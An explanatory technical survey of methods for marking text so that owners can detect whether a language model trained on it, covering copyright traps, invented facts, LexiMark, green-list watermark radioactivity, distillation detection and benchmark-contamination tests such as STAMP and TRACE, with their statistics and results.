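Mapmakers used to include a fake street, and dictionary editors a made-up word, so they could recognise copies of their work. Meeus and colleagues adapted these copyright traps to language models. They used the open model LLaMA-2 7B to generate odd sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted one sequence into each of several thousand public-domain books, up to 1,000 times per book. CroissantLLM was then trained on the books. The best test divided CroissantLLM's loss on a trap by LLaMA-2's loss on it, which corrects for traps that are easy to predict.

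| Length of trap | AUC after 100 copies | AUC after 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best result is weak evidence about any one book. If an owner ranked a trap among unused traps of the same kind, the average p-value would be one minus the AUC, or about 0.25, so the owner would have to combine results from many books. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, more than the average book in the experiment contained. This kind of trap therefore suits websites that can hide text from readers. Routine removal of duplicate text may delete such traps by accident, according to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024).

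This seems hard to reconcile with the hashes that BLOOM memorised after 90 occurrences or fewer. But BLOOM-176B trained on about 2 tokens per parameter, and CroissantLLM on about 2,300. All the copies of a trap were also in the same book, and some ordinary-looking sequences are much easier to predict than others, which makes a memorised one harder to pick out. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, inserted texts likewise became easier to identify the more often they occurred. Wei and colleagues expected models to grow faster than their training data, which would favour the owner, but Meeus and colleagues point to a trend towards small models with very large training sets. The BLOOM figure is therefore a poor guide to how many copies a newspaper would need today.

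Meeus and colleagues report how well the test separates two groups of traps, but give no p-value for an individual owner. Wei and colleagues say that traps cannot provide one because they lack randomness. Zhang and colleagues treat traps as random marks that only lack a ranking test. This seems closer to the truth, since the traps came from a random process. An owner could generate 1,000 traps in the same way, pick one at random to publish, and rank it among the rest.

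In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) inserted an invented fact instead of a fixed sequence. In their main example, a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They drew each detail at random from a list of about 50 plausible ones, then had a language model write many different documents about the pie. No long phrase recurs, so a filter for repeated text would find little. To test a model, they compared its loss on the fact with its loss on 1,000 versions with other details, such as a pie from France with turkey.

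The number of details limits how small a p-value the ranking can give. If the only detail is a country chosen from a list of 50, the p-value can't fall below 0.02. Four details, each from a list of 50, allow 6.25 million combinations, so the p-value can be much smaller. In models with 160 million parameters and 100 million tokens of training data, the mark was significant at the 5% level once there were at least 256 documents about the pie. Cui and colleagues also trained OLMo-7B, a larger model that had already completed its main training, on another 100 million tokens, including 1,000 such documents, and got a z-score of −5.4. Those documents made up roughly half a percent of the added data, which is a large share for a mark.

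An invented fact could also spread. If a food blogger copied the recipe from the newspaper's site, a model could learn it from the blog, as the model trained on Wikipedia learned about Harry Potter. Cui and colleagues propose hiding the documents from human visitors, which reduces this risk and avoids misinforming readers.

*LexiMark*, by German, Antebi and colleagues (2025), marks a text by replacing some of its words. It finds the rarest words in each sentence, usually five, and swaps each for an even rarer synonym where possible, such as "sluggish" for "lazy". Models tend to memorise unusual wording better. On excerpts from books, with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the marking raised the AUC of a standard membership test from 0.69 to 0.95. On other texts and models, the gain was sometimes only a few points.

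LexiMark has no secret key. The same text and settings always give the same synonyms, so there is no set of equally likely alternatives to rank. German and colleagues instead compare marked texts that the model may have trained on with marked texts that it certainly did not. In their experiments, as few as six texts from each group were enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 without marking. Both groups came from a single dataset, but a newspaper that used its newer articles as the second group would again face the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. It could avoid this by marking all its articles and withholding a random selection, but few newspapers would want to leave articles unpublished.

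### Tests that need only the model's answers

If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, an owner who planted an invented fact can ask the model about it. Cui and colleagues trained their marked version of OLMo-7B to answer trivia questions, then asked it about each planted detail of the pie 100 times. It answered correctly 76.5% of the time on average. They then scored the same answers as if other, randomly chosen details had been correct. The planted details scored 15.8 standard deviations above the average for the random ones.

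*SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) describes a mark for people who control only a handful of texts. The owner takes the opening of a text, has a language model reword it at least 16 times, and gives each version a different continuation. A model trained on all of them learns that many different continuations can follow nearly the same opening. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it to continue the original opening 60 times, then does the same with the opening's last three words removed. If the model trained on the marked versions, the first few words it writes at the point where the continuations diverged should vary unusually.

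The comparison produces a t-statistic, but it can't be converted to a p-value in the usual way. The 1,770 pairs from each set of 60 continuations overlap so much that treating them as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence, so Wu and Cao use the statistic only as a score. They compare it with the same model's score before the suspected training, or with scores for 60 unmarked texts, and flag anything more than two standard deviations from the average. All three marked texts in the second test stood out clearly. However, this threshold would flag about one unmarked text in 20 if the scores follow a normal curve, and it doesn't come from a random draw by the owner. The method also failed on a model with 1 billion parameters and gave a weaker signal with 9 billion than with 4 billion.

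The word-pair mark of Huang and colleagues can be tested using only text from the suspect model. They randomly pick 250 pairs of words that are fairly common in a dataset, and these pairs are the secret key. A language model then makes small edits to the dataset so that the two words of each pair appear in the same passage more often. To test a suspect model, they collect 20,000 short texts from it and count the pairs, secret or not, whose words occur together noticeably more often than in the original data. Suppose that 2% of all possible pairs do. If the model had not trained on the marked data, about 5 of the 250 secret pairs should be among them. If 15 are, the p-value is about 0.0002.

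The method was tested on four open models that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, specialised set of texts) on small datasets of exam questions. At the 5% significance level, the test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs. This is little evidence of whether it would work for a newspaper whose articles are a tiny part of a model's main training data.

| Mark | Access to the suspect model | Does the test give a valid p-value? |
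|---|---|---|
| Random string | Token probabilities | Yes, from the rank among unused strings |
| Lookalike characters | Token probabilities | Yes, from the rank among unused patterns |
| Copyright trap | Token probabilities | Not as published, but a random draw and a ranking would give one |
| Invented fact | Token probabilities, or answers to questions | Yes, if the owner draws the details at random and the fact doesn't spread |
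| LexiMark | Token probabilities | Only if the owner withholds marked texts at random |
| SLIM | Text only | No, the threshold comes from an earlier model or from unmarked texts |
| Word pairs | Text only | Yes, from the random choice of pairs |

A green-list key is also chosen at random, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to a random string spread through a whole text. When an owner paraphrases documents with a green-list watermark, training on them can therefore show up as a slight preference for the words that the key favoured, even if the model hasn't memorised any particular sentence.

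## What happens when a model is trained on green-list text?

Green-list text leaves a trace, called radioactivity, in a model trained on it. A provider that marks its output can therefore test whether another company has trained on that output. Researchers first used the term for marked images. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in language models and developed a statistical test for it.

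Suppose a provider adds a green-list watermark to its chatbot's answers, and a rival collects thousands of these answers to fine-tune its own model. The rival doesn't have the key, and its software adds no watermark. If its model still uses green words more often than chance would explain, the bias must come from the training text.

### What the model learns

In the weather example, the watermark raised the probability of "grey" from 27% to 73% when "grey" was green. If the provider uses a two-token window, this green list applies whenever the last two words are "cold and". The rival's model trains on sentences in which "grey" follows "cold and" unusually often, so it learns to predict "grey" more often after those words.

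A model trained on green-list text learns which words tended to follow particular windows of preceding words, not the rule that produced the lists. Learning the pattern for one window doesn't help it after another, such as "warm and", because the hash produces an unrelated green list for that window. After a window that never appeared in its marked training text, the model picks green words only at the rate expected by chance.

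A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token windows. Sander and colleagues' training set had about 14 million tokens, so it could contain at most 0.6% of those windows. Most of the rest never occur in real text, but many do, and the rival's model will often produce them.

The simplest test, running the ordinary detector on text written by the rival's model, mostly measures noise. Suppose the green fraction is 25%, the model picks green words 30% of the time after windows it learned from marked text, and one token in ten follows such a window. The overall green share is then 25.5%, and a z-score of 4 requires about 120,000 tokens. If the provider could score only the tokens that follow learned windows, it would need 1,200 of them, or about 12,000 tokens of text.

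### Reading mode and the window filter

How closely the provider can target these windows depends on its access to the suspect model and whether it knows the training text. With open access, it can run any text through the model and see the next-token probabilities, while with closed access it can only send prompts and read the answers. The provider may also know the training text if the rival used an identifiable account and the provider kept every answer it sent there. If the rival used anonymous accounts, the provider has no such record.

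With open access, the provider can use what Sander and colleagues call reading mode. It feeds marked text to the suspect model and, at each position, records which token the model considers most likely to come next. It then checks whether that token is green, using the window from the marked text. The tokens already in the text don't count, since the provider's own software made them green. If $G$ of the $N$ scored predictions are green, the p-value is

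$$p=\sum_{g=G}^{N}\binom{N}{g}\gamma^{g}(1-\gamma)^{N-g}.$$

If the provider knows the training text, it runs the suspect model on that text. Otherwise it generates new marked text of a similar kind, which will share many windows with the text the rival used. Either way, the suspect model makes predictions where it is most likely to have learned something. Reading mode is also quick, because one pass through a text produces a prediction at every position.

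With closed access, the provider has to score the model's own writing. It sends prompts that resemble the likely training data and scores a token in the answers only if the token's window appears in the known training text or in newly generated marked text. When the provider knew the text and 1% of the training data was marked, this filter lowered the average p-value after 75,000 tokens from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹². When the provider didn't know the text and 10% of the data was marked, the filter lowered the average only from 10⁻⁴·⁷ to 10⁻⁵·², even after 1.5 million tokens.

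### Why the test must ignore copied words

These tests score so many tokens that a tiny bias can look like strong evidence. In their main open-access test, Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions with a green fraction of 25%. A green share of 25.4% would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, so a bias of less than half a percentage point could lead to a false accusation.

Two rules prevent this. The first, which the ordinary detector also follows, is to score each combination of window and next token only once. This matters more here because phrases recur more often in a million tokens than in a single essay.

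The other rule is that the test scores a prediction only the first time its window appears in the text, because later predictions may be copied. Suppose the marked text reads "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." and "nice" is green after "weather is". At the second "weather is", any competent model will probably predict "nice" because it followed the same phrase earlier. That prediction is green, but the model took it from the text in front of it, not from its training. With closed access, the test also ignores any window that was already in the prompt, since a model that repeats part of a marked question also repeats the question's green words.

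To check the rules, Sander and colleagues tested a model that had not been trained on watermarked text. A valid test should give such a model an average p-value of about 0.5.

| Access | Average p-value with both rules | Average p-value without the copying rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed | 0.42 | Below 10⁻³⁰ |

Without the copying rule, the closed-access test would almost certainly have wrongly flagged an unmarked model. With both rules, the averages are still slightly below 0.5, perhaps because different windows can share some tokens. The check also covers only a few dozen runs, with different keys and texts but the same unmarked model. As with the ordinary detector, this is enough to reveal a large error but not to confirm p-values as small as 10⁻⁵.

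### How much marked text is enough

For the main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B, an open model from Meta, write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The watermark had a green fraction of 0.25, a logit bias of 3 and a two-token window. They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on mixtures in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the pairs were watermarked. The remaining pairs came from Llama-2-chat-7B without the watermark. They chose Llama-1 because it was originally trained on different data, so the two models would not resemble each other simply because they shared a base.

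| Access to the suspect model | Training text | Marked share that gave an average p-value below 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Known | 1% (below 10⁻³⁰) |
| Closed | Known | 1% (below 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Open | Unknown | 5% |
| Closed | Unknown | About 10% |

The provider doesn't need to know exactly which texts the rival trained on. In the open-access test with 5% marked data, the average p-value was still about 10⁻⁶ when the rival had used only one in a thousand of the texts in the provider's records. A membership inference test based on the model's loss stopped working when that share fell below about 2%, because the texts the rival hadn't used hid the effect of the ones it had.

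The closed-access result for unknown text is less certain. It took about 1.5 million tokens of the model's writing, or some 10,000 queries, and the weakest of ten runs with 10% marked data had a p-value of about 0.004. All ten runs used the same trained model with different prompts, so they don't show how much the result would vary with retraining. Sander and colleagues caution that 5% marked data will not always be enough with open access.

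The rival would have little reason to suspect that its data was marked. The fine-tuned models had similar average scores on four benchmarks whether none (15.8), 5% (15.9) or all (15.7) of their training data was marked. On a fifth, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the scores were 33.6, 34.7 and 31.0.

### What strengthens or weakens the trace

A wider window makes the watermark much harder to detect in the trained model. In a separate experiment, Sander and colleagues had a model continue the openings of Wikipedia articles, trained Llama-1-7B only on marked continuations, and scored 30,000 tokens with closed access. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and 0.04 with four. The ordinary detector could find all three watermarks in the training text about equally well. A wider window makes each exact combination of tokens rarer, so the model has fewer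 chances to learn it and the test has fewer chances to find it again. Gumbel-max, the sampling-based watermark, also became harder to detect as the window widened.

The trace is also stronger when the model fits its training text more closely. With only marked training data, open access and 10,000 predictions, the average p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the data, 10⁻²⁹ after two, 10⁻³³ after three and 10⁻³⁵ after four. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, had a larger effect than the number of passes. Raising it tenfold lowered the average p-value from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸.

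A rival can save money by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. One such method, Q-LoRA, weakened the trace, giving an average p-value of 10⁻¹¹. A later round of training on human-written text also weakens it. Model size made little difference. The results were almost the same when the suspect model had 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and when the marked text came from a model with 65 billion.

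The watermark was also easier to detect in the trained model when people had written the rest of the training data. When 10% of the data was marked, the average p-value was about 10⁻³² if the rest was human text, and 10⁻¹⁵ if it was unmarked text from the same provider's model. Sander and colleagues suggest that human text shares fewer phrases with the marked text. Unmarked machine text probably contains many of the same windows, followed by words chosen without the green lists, so training on it weakens the model's bias towards green words.

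A provider may miss the trace if it tests text unlike the marked training data. After a suspect model was trained on marked English text, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but p-values from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.008 in four other languages. The provider could test several languages or subjects and combine the p-values.

### Teaching a watermark on purpose

In these experiments, the trace is a by-product of training on someone else's text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, instead tried to teach a model a watermark deliberately, so that open models would mark their own text. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it with software that leaves out the watermark, so the researchers built the preference for green-list words into the model's parameters.

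"On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models" compares two ways to train one model, the student, to reproduce the watermark of another, the teacher. In the first, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities after the green-list bias has altered them. The student can do this while reading ordinary human text, so it never has to train on watermarked text. In the second, the student trains on watermarked text that the teacher wrote. The training set had 640,000 samples of 256 tokens each, all watermarked, and Llama 2 7B was both teacher and student.

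The students then wrote 200-token texts, and the researchers ran the ordinary detector on them. These are the median p-values for a green fraction of 0.25 and a logit bias of 2:

| Window width h | Watermark added by software | Taught through probabilities | Taught through marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed green list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
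| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a fixed list, the student only has to learn a general preference for certain words. With a one-token window, it has to learn a separate list for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, but each token appears about 5,000 times on average in the 164 million tokens of marked text. A two-token window has about a billion possible values, and the student fails to learn most of the watermark. Five times as much training through probabilities lowered the median p-value for the two-token window from 0.1 to 0.012, so the student was still learning when the shorter training ended.

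The ordinary detector can find the watermark in text a model writes freely, but only after the model has trained heavily on text marked using a very narrow window. Gu and colleagues needed the model's preference for green-list tokens to be strong enough to detect in every short text. A provider that suspects a rival of training on its outputs can combine much weaker evidence over hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is why Sander and colleagues could detect a watermark with a two-token window when only a small part of the training data was marked.

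### Detecting a copied model

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation, and a company can use it to copy many of a competitor's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. According to Anthropic, around 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice, so the outputs the company collects will increasingly be marked. However, the large providers don't use the plain green list, so it matters whether their watermarks can also be detected in a student model.

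Sampling-based watermarks left detectable traces in student models in a test that Sander and colleagues ran on TextSeal, their 2026 watermark. A 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote out its reasoning on 5,000 maths problems, and they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on the roughly 2,000 to 2,400 solutions that passed their quality checks. They did this separately for TextSeal, Gumbel-max and Google's SynthID-Text, each with a three-token window. Reading mode gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. TextSeal's lead came partly from having more usable solutions. When each student trained on the same number, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

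Copying also raised the student model's score on a set of school maths problems from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%. But the experiment tested the easiest case for the provider, which had open access to the student model and the exact text used to train it. A company that has copied a commercial chatbot may well keep its own model behind an interface that returns only text.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, examined that harder case. They trained 1,200 students for each window width, using 24 different models and a teacher marked with TextSeal. All of the training text was marked, but the tester had closed access and didn't know which text the students had used. The closed-access test from 2024 found few of the students, especially with wider windows, so Chang and colleagues developed a new one:

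1. The provider collects answers from the suspect model. It then has its own model write answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each set of answers, it calculates how the parameters of a small unmarked model would have to change to make those answers more probable. The result is a direction, called a gradient.
3. It removes the parts of these directions that unmarked models share, since they reflect the subject and format of the answers and not the watermark.
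4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match that of the suspect model.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000, so the test relies on a random draw, as the newspaper's hidden string does. The table gives the share of students that each test detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The green-list columns come from a smaller experiment with one type of student and 50 students per window width.

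| Window width h | TextSeal, 2024 test | TextSeal, new test | Green list, 2024 test | Green list, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% | 8% | 100% |
| 2 | 12% | 66% | 4% | 56% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% | 2% | 34% |

The 2024 test did much worse here than in its original evaluation, where 10% marked data was about enough for detection with a two-token window. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the students here trained on only 1,900 solutions, and training updated only a small set of added parameters. The size of that set had a large effect on the new test. With a three-token window and a 1% false-positive rate, the new test detected 16% of students with the smallest set and all of them with a set 32 times as large.

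A copier can also weaken the trace by lowering the teacher's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, if the provider's interface allows it. When Chang and colleagues halved the temperature, the detection rate of the 2024 test with a one-token window fell from 26% to 2%. The new test still detected 99%.

The detection method's main weakness is that the provider has to guess what the student learned. With a one-token window, it detected 96% of the students when the provider asked problems from the maths collection they had trained on, but only 3% with problems from an easier maths collection and none with code or ordinary chat. With a three-token window, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student instead picks up a different kind of mark from the scores another model gives the student's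 answers, without training on that model's text.

A provider could instead change the watermark so that students learn it more easily. The plain green list gives every green token the same bonus, including words that a student would almost never write. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small stand-in for the student, called a proxy, to decide how much to favour each token. If the proxy gives token $k$ a probability $q_k$, and all green tokens together have a probability $Q$, they add to the token's logit

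$$\lambda\,q_k(1-Q)\ \text{ if it is green,}\qquad -\lambda\,q_k\,Q\ \text{ if it is red.}$$

Apart from the strength λ, each expression measures how much the proxy's total green probability would rise if its logit for that token rose slightly. The method therefore favours the tokens from which the student would learn most about the green list.

The new method has a large effect only where several words are plausible. In the weather example, suppose that "sugary" is the only green word and has a probability of 0.2%. A plain green list with a bias of 6 would raise that to 42%. With λ = 140, the new method would leave it at about 0.3%, provided the proxy and the teacher agree on the probabilities. If "grey" were green and "overcast" red, the new method would pick "grey" almost every time.

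At those two strengths, the teacher's accuracy on school maths problems was nearly the same, at 66% with the plain green list and 67% with the new method. Xu and colleagues then trained 100 students on text from each version and 100 on unmarked text. In the most realistic case, with closed access, unknown training text and a student that differed from the proxy, the new method detected 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones. The plain green list detected 24%. The advantage disappeared in some easier tests, such as when the provider knew the training text and the student differed from the proxy.

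Both methods made the teacher noticeably worse. With the plain green list, the teacher's accuracy was around 80% at a bias of 5 and roughly 14 percentage points lower at the stronger bias used in this comparison. Because few paying customers would accept that, Xu and colleagues expect a provider to switch the watermark on only when a stream of requests looks like an attempt to copy the model. The copier may then collect a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and when the marked share was small, neither method left much of a trace in the copier's model.

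## Can data owners use green-list paraphrases to protect a dataset?

A data owner, such as a newspaper, can leave the same kind of trace with human writing by having a watermarked language model paraphrase it and publishing the paraphrase instead of the original. The model has to rewrite the text because a green list works only while a model is choosing words. Researchers have tried this with exam questions, abstracts of research papers, newsletters and novels. Their methods differ mainly in how the owner tests a suspect model afterwards, and some tests can detect much fainter traces than others.

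### Rewriting the documents

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The owner draws a secret key at random, usually a separate one for each dataset.
2. The owner splits each document into passages and has a model with a green-list watermark reword them without changing the meaning.
3. The owner publishes only the rewritten version. A company that finds the original online could train on that instead, and its model would learn nothing about the key.
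4. To test a suspect model, the owner runs it on the published text in reading mode and counts how many of its predicted next tokens are green.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a school science question that asks what determines an object's acceleration besides its mass. With a logit bias of δ = 4, the paraphraser wrote "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", and 73% of the tokens were green. When it paraphrased the question without the watermark, 47% were green.

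That question loses nothing when paraphrased, but other texts do. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, paraphrased novels, Wikipedia articles and computer code with several watermarks. In their sample from *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge's joke that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about the ghost became a remark about gristle and flesh, and the crumb of cheese disappeared from the list of things the ghost might be. The paraphrase still scored 0.90 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. That sample used Gumbel-max, but a green-list paraphrase carries the same risk. A newspaper might accept such losses in a market report, but probably not in a column.

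Human judges also prefer green-list rewrites less often than automatic judges do. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) asked 40 researchers to assess rewrites of their own abstracts. Four preferred the rewrite, 24 found it acceptable, 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major ones. GPT-4, given the same task, preferred the rewrite 83% of the time. A newspaper that used this method would therefore need an editor to check each article.

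Fernandez and colleagues found that larger paraphrasing models preserve meaning better, but their word choices are more predictable, which leaves less room for a watermark. Only the smaller models produced the strongest watermarks. A data owner has more time than a chatbot provider, whose users are waiting for an answer, so the owner can use beam search, which improved the quality of green-list rewrites at a given watermark strength. Splitting long documents also helps. When a small model rewrote 4,000-token excerpts from Dickens in one go, it shortened them by 30% on average. Splitting them into 500-token pieces reduced this to 14% and made the watermark much easier to detect.

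Code is a much worse candidate, because most changes to a program break it. With Gumbel-max and an 8-billion-parameter paraphraser at an ordinary temperature, 92% of short Python functions still passed their tests, but the detector found the mark in only 3% of those, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At a higher temperature, 71% of the functions passed and the detector found the mark in 29% of them. A 70-billion-parameter model kept at least 90% of the functions working at every temperature, but the detector found the mark in none. Green lists did worse than Gumbel-max, losing correctness faster as the bias rose. The functions averaged only 80 to 180 tokens, so an owner could get more evidence by combining many of them, but a model can't learn much from a watermark that changed hardly any words.

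Mathematics has a similar problem. Sander and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter paraphraser made some mathematical questions incoherent, and that such errors can be hard to spot. A 70-billion-parameter model fixed some of the errors, but it needed δ = 8 to produce the same share of green tokens as the smaller model did with δ = 2. Sander and colleagues suggest surrounding a question with watermarked filler text when the question itself can't be changed.

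### Marking a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. If the questions end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well from memory. Benchmarks suit green-list paraphrasing because their exact wording matters less than a novel's, provided that the rewritten questions still rank models correctly.

Rastogi and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks rewritten as green-list paraphrases. No score changed by more than about three points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The lookalike characters used by Wei and colleagues, which change the tokens a model receives, lowered scores on the same benchmarks by as much as 29 points.

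To measure how much contamination the mark can reveal, Sander and colleagues rewrote two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and 5,000 questions from MMLU. They used a green fraction of 0.5, a two-token window and a different key for each benchmark. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting all the questions and answers 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. For δ = 4, the table shows each model's gain in accuracy over the clean model and the p-value from reading mode.

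| Times inserted | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU subset (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 10⁻³ | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

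For a similar gain, the test gave stronger evidence on the larger benchmarks because it had more predictions to score. On the smallest benchmark, a model could gain three points without the test clearly detecting it. Larger gains, which distort comparisons between models the most, were easy to detect.

The p-value also tracked the score gain across model sizes. The smaller models memorised less and needed more insertions to improve, but once they had gained about six points on MMLU, their p-values were near 10⁻⁵, close to that of the larger model with a similar gain. A benchmark owner can use the test as a rough measure of how much a model has benefited. A newspaper has a harder task because it wants to detect any use of its articles, even use that barely changed the model.

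### Why a wider window helped

In the 2024 fine-tuning study, narrow windows left a much stronger trace than wide ones. With the benchmarks, Sander and colleagues found the opposite. These are their results for ARC-Easy after 16 insertions:

| Window width h | Green share of predictions | Predictions scored | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed green list) | 53% | 5,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 53% | 28,000 | 10⁻²⁶ |
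| 2 | 53% | 47,000 | 10⁻³⁹ |

The difference comes from the rule that the test scores each combination of window and predicted token only once. With a one-token window, a common word such as "the" is the whole window every time it appears, so many predictions in a small benchmark are repeats. With two tokens, more of the combinations are new. When half of the vocabulary is green and the model picks green tokens 53% of the time, the z-score for $N$ predictions is

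$$z=\frac{0.53N-0.5N}{\sqrt{0.25N}}=0.06\sqrt{N},$$

which gives about 4, 10 and 13 for the three rows.

In the 2024 study, the test scored 30,000 tokens at every width, so a wide window brought no such benefit. A narrow window also recurred often enough in the training text for the model to learn a strong preference for its green words. ARC-Easy was too short for that, and the green share was no higher with narrow windows. The results probably also differ because the 2024 comparison tested text that the suspect model wrote itself, which contains few of the exact wide windows from its training. A benchmark owner tests the model on the same questions it may have trained on, so the test text contains all of their windows, whatever the width.

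### STAMP's comparison with unpublished rewrites

The radioactivity test compares the share of a model's predictions that are green with the share expected by chance. STAMP, a method by Rastogi and colleagues, instead compares how well the model predicts different rewrites of the same documents. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a different watermark key each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private. A suspect model that never trained on the published version should not predict it better than the private ones.

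The test uses perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss and falls when a model predicts a text better. For document $i$, let $x_i$ be the public version and $y_{i1},\dots,y_{im}$ the $m$ private ones. The owner calculates

$$d_i=\mathrm{PPL}(x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{PPL}(y_{ij}),\qquad t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference over $n$ documents and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A strongly negative $t$ means that the model consistently finds the public versions easier to predict.

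Comparing versions of the same document removes most of the noise. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20 on the public version of a newspaper's tax law article and 21 on the private versions. For a football report, it has a perplexity of 8 on the public version and 8.5 on the private versions. The difference between the two subjects is far larger than the effect of training, but it cancels out when the owner subtracts the public perplexity from the private one for each article.

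In their main experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, an open model that had already completed its main training, on another 6.7 billion tokens. These included 1,000 rewritten questions from each of four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and no benchmark made up more than 0.001% of the text.

| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
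| Without the pairing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Without the watermark | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The watermark is useful but not essential, since even plain paraphrases gave p-values of 0.02 or lower. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the watermark makes the public wording slightly more unusual and so easier to memorise. Five private versions were enough, and adding more helped little. The method also worked on 500 abstracts, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹², and on 44 posts from a newsletter about AI, with a p-value of 0.002.

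Rastogi and colleagues then compared STAMP directly with the radioactivity test, using a weaker watermark than Sander and colleagues (δ = 2) and inserting each question four times in 2 billion tokens of training text. The radioactivity test gave p-values of 0.61 for ARC-Challenge and 0.13 for MMLU, so it detected neither benchmark. STAMP's p-values were too small to distinguish from zero. Rastogi and colleagues explain that the radioactivity test depends on the model learning the watermark's preference for individual tokens, which requires a stronger watermark and more repetition.

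Reading mode also misses much of what the model has learned. Suppose the marked text says "cold and grey", and training raises the model's probability for "grey" from 20% to 35% while "overcast" remains the likeliest word. Reading mode records "overcast" both before and after training, so it shows no change. STAMP instead uses the sentence's perplexity, which falls as the probability of "grey" rises.

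A further check supports this explanation. Rastogi and colleagues marked new questions from the same benchmarks with the same public keys and tested the contaminated model on them. The p-values ranged from 0.15 to 0.56, so the model showed no clear general preference for the keys' green words, although it had memorised something about the particular questions it had read.

The comparison doesn't show that the radioactivity test always fails after four repetitions. Rastogi and colleagues were testing a competing method, and they used smaller samples of questions than Sander and colleagues did. They also write that the original study needed around 16 repetitions for low p-values, but that study detected four repetitions of MMLU with a stronger watermark (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶). For ARC-Challenge, even the stronger watermark gave a p-value of only 0.06.

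### Tests for other kinds of access

STAMP needs the probabilities that the suspect model gives to each token, but a company may offer only a chat window. TRACE, the method in *Leave No TRACE*, is designed for this case. The owner rewrites a dataset with SynthID-Text, Google's sampling-based watermark, and later asks the suspect model the dataset's questions. A separate model estimates the entropy at each token of the answers, and the owner scores only the highest-entropy positions, where the watermark had the most influence on the training text.

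In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned three models on each of four fully marked datasets and scored 40,000 of every 100,000 tokens. Ten of the 12 p-values were below 10⁻⁸, and the other two were 0.03 and 0.05. Each model trained on a small dataset three times, so the results are little evidence of what would happen with a newspaper whose articles are a tiny part of a much larger collection. The p-values may also be poorly calibrated. For models that had not trained on the marked data, six of the 12 p-values were 0.98 or higher, and a valid test should give a value that high only about once in 50.

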